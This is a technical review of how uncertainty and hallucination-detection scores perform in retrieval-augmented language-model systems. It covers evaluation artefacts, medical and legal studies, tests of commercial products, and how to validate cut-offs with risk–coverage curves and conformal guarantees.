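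With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 marked 381 of the roughly 499 correct answers as hallucinations, mostly because they added true details that the reference lacked. With the second, it marked 76. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the human labels under both instructions (kappa 0.69–0.76). Two leading models interpreted the same instruction differently, so a more capable judge is not necessarily safer.

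When a judge rejects correct answers, a good uncertainty score can look less reliable than it is, because it gives those answers low uncertainty. The judge's mistakes can also make a score look more reliable if the rejected answers contain added detail, because that makes them longer and some scores give longer answers higher uncertainty. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score can also inflate measured reliability, since both may then make the same mistakes.

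To control for this, researchers can write the definition of an error into the judge's instructions and compare a sample of its labels with labels from people applying the same definition. This comparison can reveal serious problems. Mason and Anand's first automatic evaluator was only 68.8% accurate, partly because it missed denials such as "not a real syndrome". Its replacement agreed with a human reviewer, one of the authors, on 75 of 80 items.

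### Final answers that give the label away

Some detectors are supposed to judge a model's reasoning but mostly respond to its final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two edits that leave the reasoning unchanged. FORCE replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the step that announces the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so a detector that uses the reasoning should still work.

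Many scores had a different AUROC under FORCE than under REMOVE. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 under FORCE for all five models, but reached 0.77 and 0.80 under REMOVE for two of them. RACE, a method designed to assess reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE with one model on GPQA Diamond.

A detector can use the final answer if it only has to flag wrong answers. This becomes an artefact when researchers claim the result shows that the detector checks reasoning or the use of evidence. In RAG, such a detector could approve a correct answer that the model reached from an irrelevant passage.

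Under FORCE, every sample also ends with the same answer, as in a silent error. TRACT, a text-only score that Zollicoffer and colleagues built from features such as growing hesitation and irregular step lengths, still reached 0.67 to 0.80 on the mathematics problems. Reasoning text may therefore contain a warning even when the final answers agree. The tests covered mathematics, science and similar reasoning tasks without retrieval. On an object-tracking task, TRACT fell below 0.5 for one model.

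### The share and kind of errors in the sample

AUROC does not depend directly on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a cut-off does. Suppose a cut-off flags 70% of errors and 20% of good answers.

| Share of answers that are errors | Flagged answers that are errors | Accepted answers that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 27% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |

The same detector would look precise in a balanced test but produce mostly false alarms in a system that rarely makes mistakes. Mason and Anand therefore warn that cut-offs from their balanced set will not transfer to other uses.

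The mix of questions also affects AUROC. In one test, half of the questions had known answers and half had none, so a score could have a high AUROC by separating the two types. The pooled AUROC of 0.757 for entropy might fall if all the questions were answerable and equally difficult. Selecting hard cases can also distort results. More than half of the 76 questions in the long-answer test by Fadeeva and colleagues came from RAGTruth, and the researchers chose the ones with the most hallucinated claims.

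A random sample of real questions removes both problems. If such a sample would contain too few errors, researchers can include extra ones and weight the results back to the true error rate. They should also report AUROC separately for each type of question and each retrieval state.

### The disagreements that remain

Whether a true but unsupported answer counts as an error depends on the system's purpose. A trivia service can accept correct answers that a model gives despite insufficient context, but a law office that must cite a document cannot. A score tuned for one purpose may be useless for the other, as the results for perplexity and AlignScore show.

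Different definitions of an error do not explain the conflicting evidence on silent errors. Julka defines silent errors as wrong answers, so labelling answers by support instead of truth would not remove them. It would add more, because a true but unsupported answer that the model recalls identically in every sample would also count as an error with no disagreement between samples. The opposing evidence, that disagreement between samples ranks many errors well, also holds when answers are labelled by correctness. With that label and refusals excluded, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 across the four question sets for Llama 3B with retrieved passages.

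The claim that added text makes models overconfident is also partly supported, because Zhou and colleagues found the effect on English questions even when refusals were excluded.

Aligned labels weaken the conditional view most. Fadeeva and colleagues split Llama 3B's short answers by whether AlignScore rated their support above or below 0.5, then measured how well the uncertainty scores detected incorrect answers in each group.

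| Score | AUROC, better-supported answers | AUROC, poorly supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.754 | 0.752 |
| Average token entropy | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 0.767 | 0.807 |

None of the scores failed or reversed when support was weak. This does not refute Ansari and Agrahari's view, because the poorly supported group includes answers that contradicted a good passage, and they expect the scores to work on those. It does suggest that the reversal they describe depends heavily on counting true answers and refusals as errors. Whether the scores still detect false answers when the decisive fact is missing remains disputed, and changing the labels cannot settle it.

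## Evidence from commercial products, medicine and law

Most of the experiments described so far used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but a clinic or law office is more likely to buy a product built on a much larger model. Tests of such products, and of AI in medicine and law, have clearly found errors. Few of these tests measured whether an uncertainty score detects the errors, and even fewer did so with retrieval.

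### Commercial products when the documents lack the answer

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, uploaded the same documents to every product and asked each question three times.

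When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They had not planned these gaps, but kept them to see what each product does when no search can succeed.

| Product | Answered anyway, of 54 trials | Correct among those | Declined, all questions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 11.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
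| Google | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.2% | 97.0% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered. They differed mainly in when they declined to answer, which the researchers attribute to policy. In 89% of the other cases where CustomGPT.ai's product declined, its search had returned no sources. Google's product reported retrieved text for nearly every request and answered almost every question.

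The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which benefits from a measure on which its own product does best, but they took steps to limit this bias. Three AI judges from different companies graded the answers blind to which product wrote them, and the researchers released their logs. OpenAI's product ranked first and CustomGPT.ai's last on their main score, which subtracts four points for each wrong or ungrounded answer. The contrast between Google and OpenAI does not depend on the CustomGPT.ai results. The gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is too small to be meaningful with only 18 questions.

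The prompts for the OpenAI and Google products included an instruction on how to decline, while the prompt for CustomGPT.ai's product did not. Even with this instruction, Google's product answered 98% of the time. In Setiawan's experiments, a similar one-sentence instruction cut answering to 1% or less when every passage was unhelpful. Results from small models in a controlled prompt therefore do not reliably predict what a finished product will do.

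### Sources attached to wrong answers

Outside the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and Google's gave 70, out of roughly 3,000 each. Of these wrong answers, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's and all of Google's came with sources. OpenAI's product does not report comparable information.

Google's figure is weak evidence on its own, because its product attached retrieved text to nearly every answer, right or wrong. For both products, though, an attached source shows only that the search returned something. Rejecting answers after an empty search would have caught the silent errors in Julka's clinical stress test, but it would have missed nearly all of the two products' errors.

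Do Rosario and colleagues did not measure an uncertainty score. Between 1% and 3% of outcomes changed between repeats, and wrong answers were about equally rare, so the changed outcomes could include most of the errors or almost none. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 where they could, which reduces the variation that disagreement scores rely on. Repeating the questions at a higher temperature would help show whether disagreement between answers identifies errors, and it would be inexpensive, since the whole test cost less than $900.

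### Semantic entropy on radiology images

The clearest medical test of a text-only score did not involve retrieval. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Of these, 500 came from a public benchmark and asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ or the abnormality. The other 206 asked for a diagnosis and came from hospital cases on which four radiologists had agreed.

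Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, then grouped its own answers by meaning. A medical student judged whether a separate, low-temperature answer was correct and referred doubtful cases to two senior radiologists. The researchers calculated count-based semantic entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the maximum score, for 15 different answers, is 1.18. Even their stricter rule, which accepted questions with a score of 0.3 or less, allowed considerable disagreement, because nine answers naming one disease and six naming another give a score of 0.29.

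The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions accepted | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on accepted questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Share of wrong answers removed | 77% | 50% |
| Share of correct answers removed | 30% | 12% |

The paper's summary gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on accepted questions as 63.8%, which is probably a misprint for 68.3%. The results for the two image sets combine to 68.3%, and that figure also matches the 13.5-point gain reported in the paper.

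Much of the improvement came from changing the mix of questions. The filter kept nearly all the questions about the type of scan, which the models usually got right, and rejected most of those about abnormalities, which they usually got wrong. With accuracy within each type of question unchanged, the new mix alone would have raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to about 69% and GPT-4.1's to about 64%. An operator could get this part of the improvement, roughly seven-tenths of the total, by refusing the difficult types of question without sampling anything.

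On the benchmark's abnormality questions, the filter did not help GPT-4.1. It accepted answers to 31 of the 125 questions, and 28 of those answers were wrong. Wienholt and colleagues also show a case where GPT-4o's answers all named the same wrong type of scan, so the entropy was 0. They describe the work as a proof of concept and advise radiologists to verify any answer before acting on it. The method cost about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for comparing the answers with one another.

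### Clinical studies that include retrieval

Julka's clinical question set is one of the few direct tests of disagreement scores in medical retrieval. Every accepted answer was correct according to automated labels, but Julka describes this accuracy as an upper bound, "not a clinical safety claim".

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026), a study from the drug company Bayer, used larger and newer models. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, turned questions about patients into database queries. This differs from answering from passages, but the researchers ran it both with and without retrieval. Many questions were ambiguous. For example, "patients over 18" could refer to age at diagnosis or current age.

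The system wrote several interpretations of each question, generated three queries for each and compared the resulting answers. This gave two scores:

- **Ambiguity** measures how much the interpretations differ.
- **Instability** measures how much the answers still vary after allowing for differences between the interpretations.

In the test closest to real use, 95 of 2,180 answers were wrong. The ordinary entropy of the answers had an AUROC of 0.687. About a quarter of the queries scored above the median on both ambiguity and instability. Reviewing that quarter would catch 48 of the 95 errors, about twice as many as reviewing a random quarter. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider this insufficient for fully automated triage.

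Retrieval also made wrong answers look more stable. Their median instability fell from 0.104 without retrieval to 0.052 with it. For GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 0.296 to 0.025, slightly below the 0.030 for its correct answers. Judging from the accuracy figures, GPT-OSS made only about nine errors in each condition, so the small difference between its wrong and correct answers may be due to chance. The overall fall still suggests that the effect Soudani and colleagues found in 7-billion-parameter models can also occur in much larger ones.

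Some medical researchers have instead tested whether search results can show that retrieval has failed. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on a phone and retrieves passages from 87 guideline documents. It has no data from clinical use. Ren measured the similarity between each question and the retrieved passages. At best, similarity separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72. A strict cut-off discarded about three-quarters of the most useful passages, and most of the passages it kept were less useful ones. In a test of 300 questions with an earlier model, similarity predicted whether retrieval would improve the answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

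Ren concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the model, for instance from agreement between repeated answers, but did not test one. Partial retrieval can also make an answer vague instead of wrong, and even a score that detected every error would accept such an answer. In one example from the paper, the assistant was asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea". It retrieved a passage on treatment and named specific drugs. When the same question used the clinical term "hyperemesis gravidarum", it retrieved a definition, a student exercise and a general passage, then answered that "an antiemetic" would be given. That answer is true and the general passage supports it, but it is of little use to a midwife choosing a drug.

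Two smaller pieces of evidence concern confidence more directly. *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) reports that high-entropy answers to questions about medical images were often wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) examined how retrieved documents changed the confidence of older models on medical questions.

Two other clinical studies counted errors but did not test whether an uncertainty score could detect them. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, physicians assessed answers to questions from informed-consent consultations. They found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers from ChatGPT without retrieval and 5 of 52 with it. For four of those five, the supplied documents had no information on the question. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found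 that retrieval reduced hallucinations from 42% to 4% on questions about a German surgical guideline, according to an automated judge.

*Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* uses token entropy to measure hallucination, so it assumes that the two are linked and does not test this. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) recommend semantic entropy as a safety gate in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, but this is a perspective article and does not test the method. *A mini-review of medical question answering for Bangla* describes uncertainty measurement as neglected in medical question answering.

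### Specialist medical questions

A score that works on routine medical questions may fail on specialist ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence before retrieval to decide whether it should search. The main model was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and the confidence signal was the gap in probability between its top two options.

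On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the signal predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.781, but searching raised accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. On specialist questions with ten options, searching raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the signal's AUROC was 0.506. Agreement between five samples did little better, with an AUROC of 0.522 on a subset of 200 questions. Searching every time was the best policy for the specialist questions.

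The specialist test left little for any uncertainty score to detect. If the model guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, an accuracy of 14.8% means it knew only about 5% of the answers and guessed nearly two-thirds of those it got right. Even a perfect measure of what the model knew would then have an AUROC of only about 0.68. The paper's tables also give different values for the same signal, from 0.39 to 0.51, so its claim that confidence is sometimes higher for wrong answers is less secure than its finding that confidence was of little use.

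The same researchers then asked five much larger models, with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, to state their confidence. Each model answered 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Accuracy, licensing exam | AUROC, licensing exam | Accuracy, specialist | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
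| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

These models did far better than guessing, so luck cannot explain most of the poor specialist results. Some of the licensing-exam figures are unreliable because they are based on too few errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, made only eight. The specialist figures are based on many more errors, but none is high enough to be relied on. A larger model therefore does not necessarily state its confidence more reliably.

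All of these scores came from answers that the models gave without retrieved passages. They are relevant to cases where retrieval returns nothing and to decisions about when to search, but they do not show how well the same models' scores would detect errors after partial or misleading retrieval.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, the main peer-reviewed test in law, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three research tools that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They ran the test in spring 2024. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so a true statement with the wrong citation could count as a hallucination.

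The researchers compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool had listed and looked for likely causes. A response could have more than one cause.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses | About 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Refusals and other incomplete responses | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
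| Hallucinations involving inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Several errors resemble misleading retrieval. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. In another response, it described a search rule as valid law and cited the case that had overturned it. A checker that looked only for related text could easily accept both answers, and repeated samples might well give the same wrong answers.

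Magesh and colleagues did not test an uncertainty score. They graded every response by hand, and a second grader agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of 48. They also rejected methods in which AI tools check themselves, including the one by Manakul and colleagues, but only as a way to grade legal answers. This leaves open whether such methods could still provide a useful warning.

These products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a newer Vals AI test in which legal tools were 78–81% accurate in July 2025, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers. In a randomised trial with 127 law students, those using a retrieval tool produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. LLRX also describes research by Anna Guo in which AI tools invented details missing from a document, such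 as a redacted liability cap. This case is close to partial retrieval, because the tool has the right contract but not the needed term.

LLRX reports no uncertainty scores from any of these three studies. The closest evidence it describes is an older study of more than 800,000 legal questions, in which models' expressed confidence did not correlate with their accuracy. That study tested general-purpose models from 2023 without retrieval.

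Outsiders would find it hard to test uncertainty scores on the commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters allow access only through their own interfaces, so a researcher might have to enter each question several times by hand. The answers are also long, averaging 350 words for Westlaw, so it would be difficult to detect one false claim among many true ones by comparing whole answers.

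### What current models change

The test by Do Rosario and colleagues is the most direct evidence of how recent models behave when the documents lack the answer. The products it tested declined to answer at rates from 2% to 83%, but these differences can't be attributed to the models alone, because each product combined a different model with its own search system and the prompts differed. The same models might also decline at different rates with reasoning turned on.

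Access to token probabilities varies by service. She and colleagues asked the five larger models to state their confidence because limits on Alibaba's API prevented them from using token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues got only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4, which is enough to calculate perplexity but not token entropy. An organisation that plans to use either score should check what its own service returns, because a hosting company may return only text even when the model's developer has published the weights.

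Text-only scores avoid this problem, but they may be poor at detecting wrong answers from newer models. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested the entropy of repeated answers on two sets of ambiguous general-knowledge questions without retrieval. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both sets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.54 and 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro. Ambiguous questions put ordinary entropy at a disadvantage, because answers to different interpretations should differ. Accounting for the interpretations raised Gemini's AUROC to 0.66 and 0.69, but Claude's stayed near 0.5. In a related test on clinical database queries, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi suggest that Gemini's errors came from consistent but incorrect outputs.

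Samples could vary more in systems that search several times, because the model writes new queries in each run. If an error requires a wrong turn at each of three searches, and each wrong turn has a probability of 0.9, all five samples would make the same error about 21% of the time, compared with 59% if only one search could go wrong. If each wrong turn had a probability of 0.99, the five samples would still all make it 86% of the time. Extra searches therefore expose errors only if the queries differ between runs, and they can also make correct answers less consistent. R2C deliberately changes the search, so its results do not show how much a leading model's searches vary on their own.

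## How to validate an uncertainty score before relying on it

A clinic or law office that reviews only the uncertain answers needs to know how many of the unreviewed answers are wrong. AUROC alone does not provide that number, because it also depends on the cut-off and on how often the system is wrong overall.

### Why a good AUROC is not enough

Suppose an alarm flags 80% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Let π be the share of all answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that the alarm flags and f the share of right answers that it flags. The error rate among unflagged answers is

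π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the alarm passes 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 810 of the 900 right ones, so 2.4% of unflagged answers (20/830) are wrong. If the retriever then starts to miss passages, the share of wrong answers could rise to 40%, and the alarm might catch only 40% of them because many are silent errors. It would then pass 240 wrong answers and 540 right ones, an error rate of about 31%.

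| Situation | Wrong answers | Share of errors caught | Flagged, of 1,000 | Error rate among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval works | 10% | 80% | 170 | 2.4% |
| Only the alarm weakens | 10% | 40% | 130 | 6.9% |
| Only the errors increase | 40% | 80% | 380 | 12.9% |
| Both happen | 40% | 40% | 220 | 30.8% |

When both happen, the number of flagged answers rises only from 170 to 220, but the error rate among accepted answers rises nearly thirteenfold. An operator who monitored only the number of flagged answers would see a modest change and miss the rise in errors.

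A score that ranks answers better can also perform poorly in use. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a case on Natural Questions where confidence ranked answers better but the system's overall utility was negative, because the researchers had calibrated it on another dataset. A better-calibrated score can also catch fewer errors. Ansari and Agrahari's combined score was better calibrated than perplexity, but it typically caught only 30% of the planted errors, compared with 37% for perplexity, when at least 95% of alarms had to be right.

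### Risk–coverage curves and target calibration error

A risk–coverage curve has one point for each possible cut-off. The horizontal axis gives coverage, and the vertical axis gives selective risk, the share of answered questions that the system got wrong. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports such points for a RAG method that declines more questions as the operator raises its cut-off.

| Cut-off | Llama 3.1 8B, coverage | Llama 3.1 8B, risk | Qwen2.5 7B, coverage | Qwen2.5 7B, risk |
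|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 85.1% | 31.1% |
| 0.15 | 79.2% | 24.0% | 77.6% | 26.2% |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 20.0% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.30 made Llama decline another 9.7% of questions. About three-quarters of the answers it withheld were wrong, so the method was good at picking out errors. But one in five of the remaining answers was still wrong, and an operator could not have learned that error rate from AUROC.

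Target calibration error measures whether a system achieves the error rate its operator asked for. The operator picks a target α, sets the cut-off on one set of labelled answers and measures the selective risk R(α) on another. Repeating this for a range of targets gives

TCE = average over α of |R(α) − α|

If the target error rates are 5%, 10% and 20% and the actual rates are 9%, 12% and 19%, the TCE is (4 + 2 + 1)/3, or 2.3 percentage points. The formula counts an error rate below the target the same as one equally far above it, so an operator should also check whether each rate is above or below its target.

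*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested both measures on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions). The study had no retrieval step. For each target, the researchers chose the most permissive cut-off that met the target on 150 questions, then tested it on another 150.

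The entropy-based scores often missed strict error-rate targets. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, no entropy cut-off brought the error rate below 15% without making the model decline nearly every question, although semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811. Phillips and colleagues trace such failures to confident errors. When Qwen answered TriviaQA questions, a large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0, and a cut-off cannot separate answers that have the same score.

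Even when a score has a good AUROC, there may be no cut-off that gives a low enough error rate. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an uncertainty score of 0, and 9 of those are wrong. The other 40 share a higher score, and 31 of them are wrong. The AUROC is 0.81, but no cut-off can bring the error rate among accepted answers below 9/60, or 15%.

The researchers then added a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be correct. The table compares semantic entropy alone with semantic entropy plus the probe.

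| Model and question set | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, with probe | TCE, entropy | TCE, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | 0.701 | 0.789 | 0.519 | 0.657 |

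The probe usually helped on average, but in three of these five cases AUROC improved while the system moved further from its error targets. Some of this is noise, because a strict cut-off may accept only a few dozen of the 150 test questions. The last row also reflects how the researchers score a system that declines every question. They use the model's ordinary error rate, so the system gets the same value as if it had answered everything. Gemma answered only 17% of the MedicalQA questions correctly, and its value of 0.657 is about what it would get under this rule if it had answered none.

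### How many answers a claim requires

A small test with no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n accepted answers are all right is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an operator needs enough answers to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, you need a test sample of 59 accepted answers with no errors. For fewer than 1%, you need 299. If the sample contains one error, the required sizes rise to 93 and 473.

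Only accepted answers count towards these totals. Julka's three-check rule accepted 7.7% of answers, so testing it would take about 770 questions to get 59 accepted answers and about 3,900 to get 299. Small tests can also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row. The same system would pass about three times in four if the test used 208 answers and allowed up to five errors, which supports the same 5% claim.

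These numbers hold only if the operator chose the cut-off before seeing the test results. Someone who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the error rate after such a choice as a separate statistical question from how well a score estimates confidence.

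*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a correction for trying several cut-offs. The operator fixes a list of K cut-offs in advance, counts the accepted answers and errors at each, and calculates an upper limit on each error rate using the exact binomial formula. Each limit must hold with confidence 1 − δ/K, where δ is the accepted overall chance of being wrong. The operator then uses the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the target. With 20 cut-offs and δ = 0.05, an errorless sample must contain 117 accepted answers to support a claim that the error rate is at most 5%, and 597 to support a claim of at most 1%. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler alternative to the binomial formula, would require 600 errorless answers for the 5% claim even with a single cut-off.

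Dong and Shinnou tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA with seven open models and 100 random splits of the data. With a target error rate of 5%, Llama 3.1 8B had a usable cut-off in every split and answered 72% of questions, with 4.2% of those answers wrong. Qwen2.5 3B had no usable cut-off in 34 splits, and Vicuna 7B had none in 99. The method reports when there is no usable cut-off, which is better than using one that the data do not support.

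The guarantee has a weakness when usable cut-offs are rare, because it limits the overall chance of adopting a bad cut-off, and finding none counts as a success. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, Vicuna 13B had a usable cut-off in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the target. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou also scanned every observed score without dividing δ by the number of attempts, so the guarantee they prove does not strictly apply to their results. They leave testing with retrieval to future work.

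Some targets are out of reach however many answers the operator labels. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share of questions a system must decline. Suppose a share μ of its answers is wrong and the target is α. Even a perfect score, which would decline only wrong answers, must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 40% of answers are wrong and the target error rate is 5%, a system with a perfect uncertainty score would have to decline 37% of all questions. With a real score, it would have to decline more. Kotte tried 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and targets of 20% or less, and the most successful method could certify only 80 of them.

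### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a cut-off that guarantees a chosen success rate, even if the underlying score is poor. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. A new case is then equally likely to fall at any position when ranked among the labelled examples.

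*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) applies this to hallucinations in RAG. Suppose an operator has 99 known hallucinations and wants to catch 95% of future ones. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest, takes the fifth as the cut-off and flags every answer with that score or higher. A new hallucination has a 5% chance of ranking among the lowest five when added to the other 99, so the operator catches it 95% of the time.

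The method does not limit false alarms. If five of the 99 known errors are silent, the fifth-lowest disagreement score is 0 and the alarm flags every answer. Julka found that 59% of errors were silent with dense retrieval, so a disagreement score could meet this guarantee in that setting only if every answer went to a person.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied another method, a filter that splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cut-off. It guarantees a chosen probability that all the remaining claims are true. An empty answer counts as true, and when the chosen probability was high, the filter often deleted so much that the answers became useless. The researchers also assumed that the retriever always supplies enough material to answer the question.

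*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a way to select passages for a person to inspect. The method returns one set of passages that may support a claim and another that may refute it. If the retriever found at least one supporting passage, there is a chosen probability that the first set includes one, and likewise for refuting passages and the second set. In the main test, with a target of 90%, the sets included a correct passage 92–93% of the time. The method scores passages one at a time, so it does not suit questions that need two passages together. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026), from Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, uses conformal prediction to keep only passages that probably come from the correct source. It also proposes diagnostics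 for whether a system is suited to this use of conformal prediction.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the guarantee closest to what a clinic needs. Its system first answers without retrieval and accepts that answer if its semantic entropy is low enough. Otherwise it retrieves passages and answers again, and it declines if the second answer is also too uncertain. The method uses labelled data to test pairs of cut-offs, one for each answer, and keeps the pairs that hold the error rate among all accepted answers within the target, with 90% confidence. At every target tried, the test error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 10 of 100 random splits of TriviaQA.

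All these guarantees are averages. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the claim filter's guarantee does not make any single answer certain. An average can also hide a high error rate when retrieval is partial. Suppose 90% of accepted answers follow complete retrieval and 2% of those are wrong, while the other 10% follow partial retrieval and 32% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.8% + 3.2% = 5%, so the system meets a 5% target even though nearly a third of its accepted answers from partial retrieval are wrong.

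### How a change in retrieval breaks the guarantee

If the share of accepted answers that follow partial retrieval doubles to 20% in that example, the overall error rate rises to 8%, even though the model, score and cut-off are unchanged. The new answers come from a different mixture from the labelled ones, so the two sets are not exchangeable. A new search index, a different passage length or a batch of added documents could cause such a shift. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting a certified error rate without the exchangeability assumption behind it.

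Even small differences between the calibration data and the test data can cause a method to miss its target. Jenkins and Cardei tested their method on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and calibrated it on separate FEVER claims. With a 90% target, the supporting set included a correct passage only 83.3% of the time. Shuffling the claims before dividing them into calibration and test groups raised this to 88.6%, which suggests that the original groups covered different kinds of Wikipedia page. The largest shortfall was for refuting passages, at 67.3% against a target of 80%.

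The same researchers ran a small test with live retrieval. They put 60 questions to a system that used ordinary keyword search and split its answers into 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 claims. For the other 18, the method included a correct passage 17 times, so the guarantee appeared to hold where it applied. But 142 claims had neither supporting nor refuting evidence, and the method did not abstain on any of them. Most of the claims were remarks about missing context rather than factual answers, so the failure rate may differ in other systems. Still, the test shows that a guarantee that assumes successful retrieval can hold without applying to most of a system's output.

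Chen and colleagues changed the answers instead of the search. When they calibrated their filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from a smaller model, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee of meeting the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. An operator would also need to know that proportion in advance.

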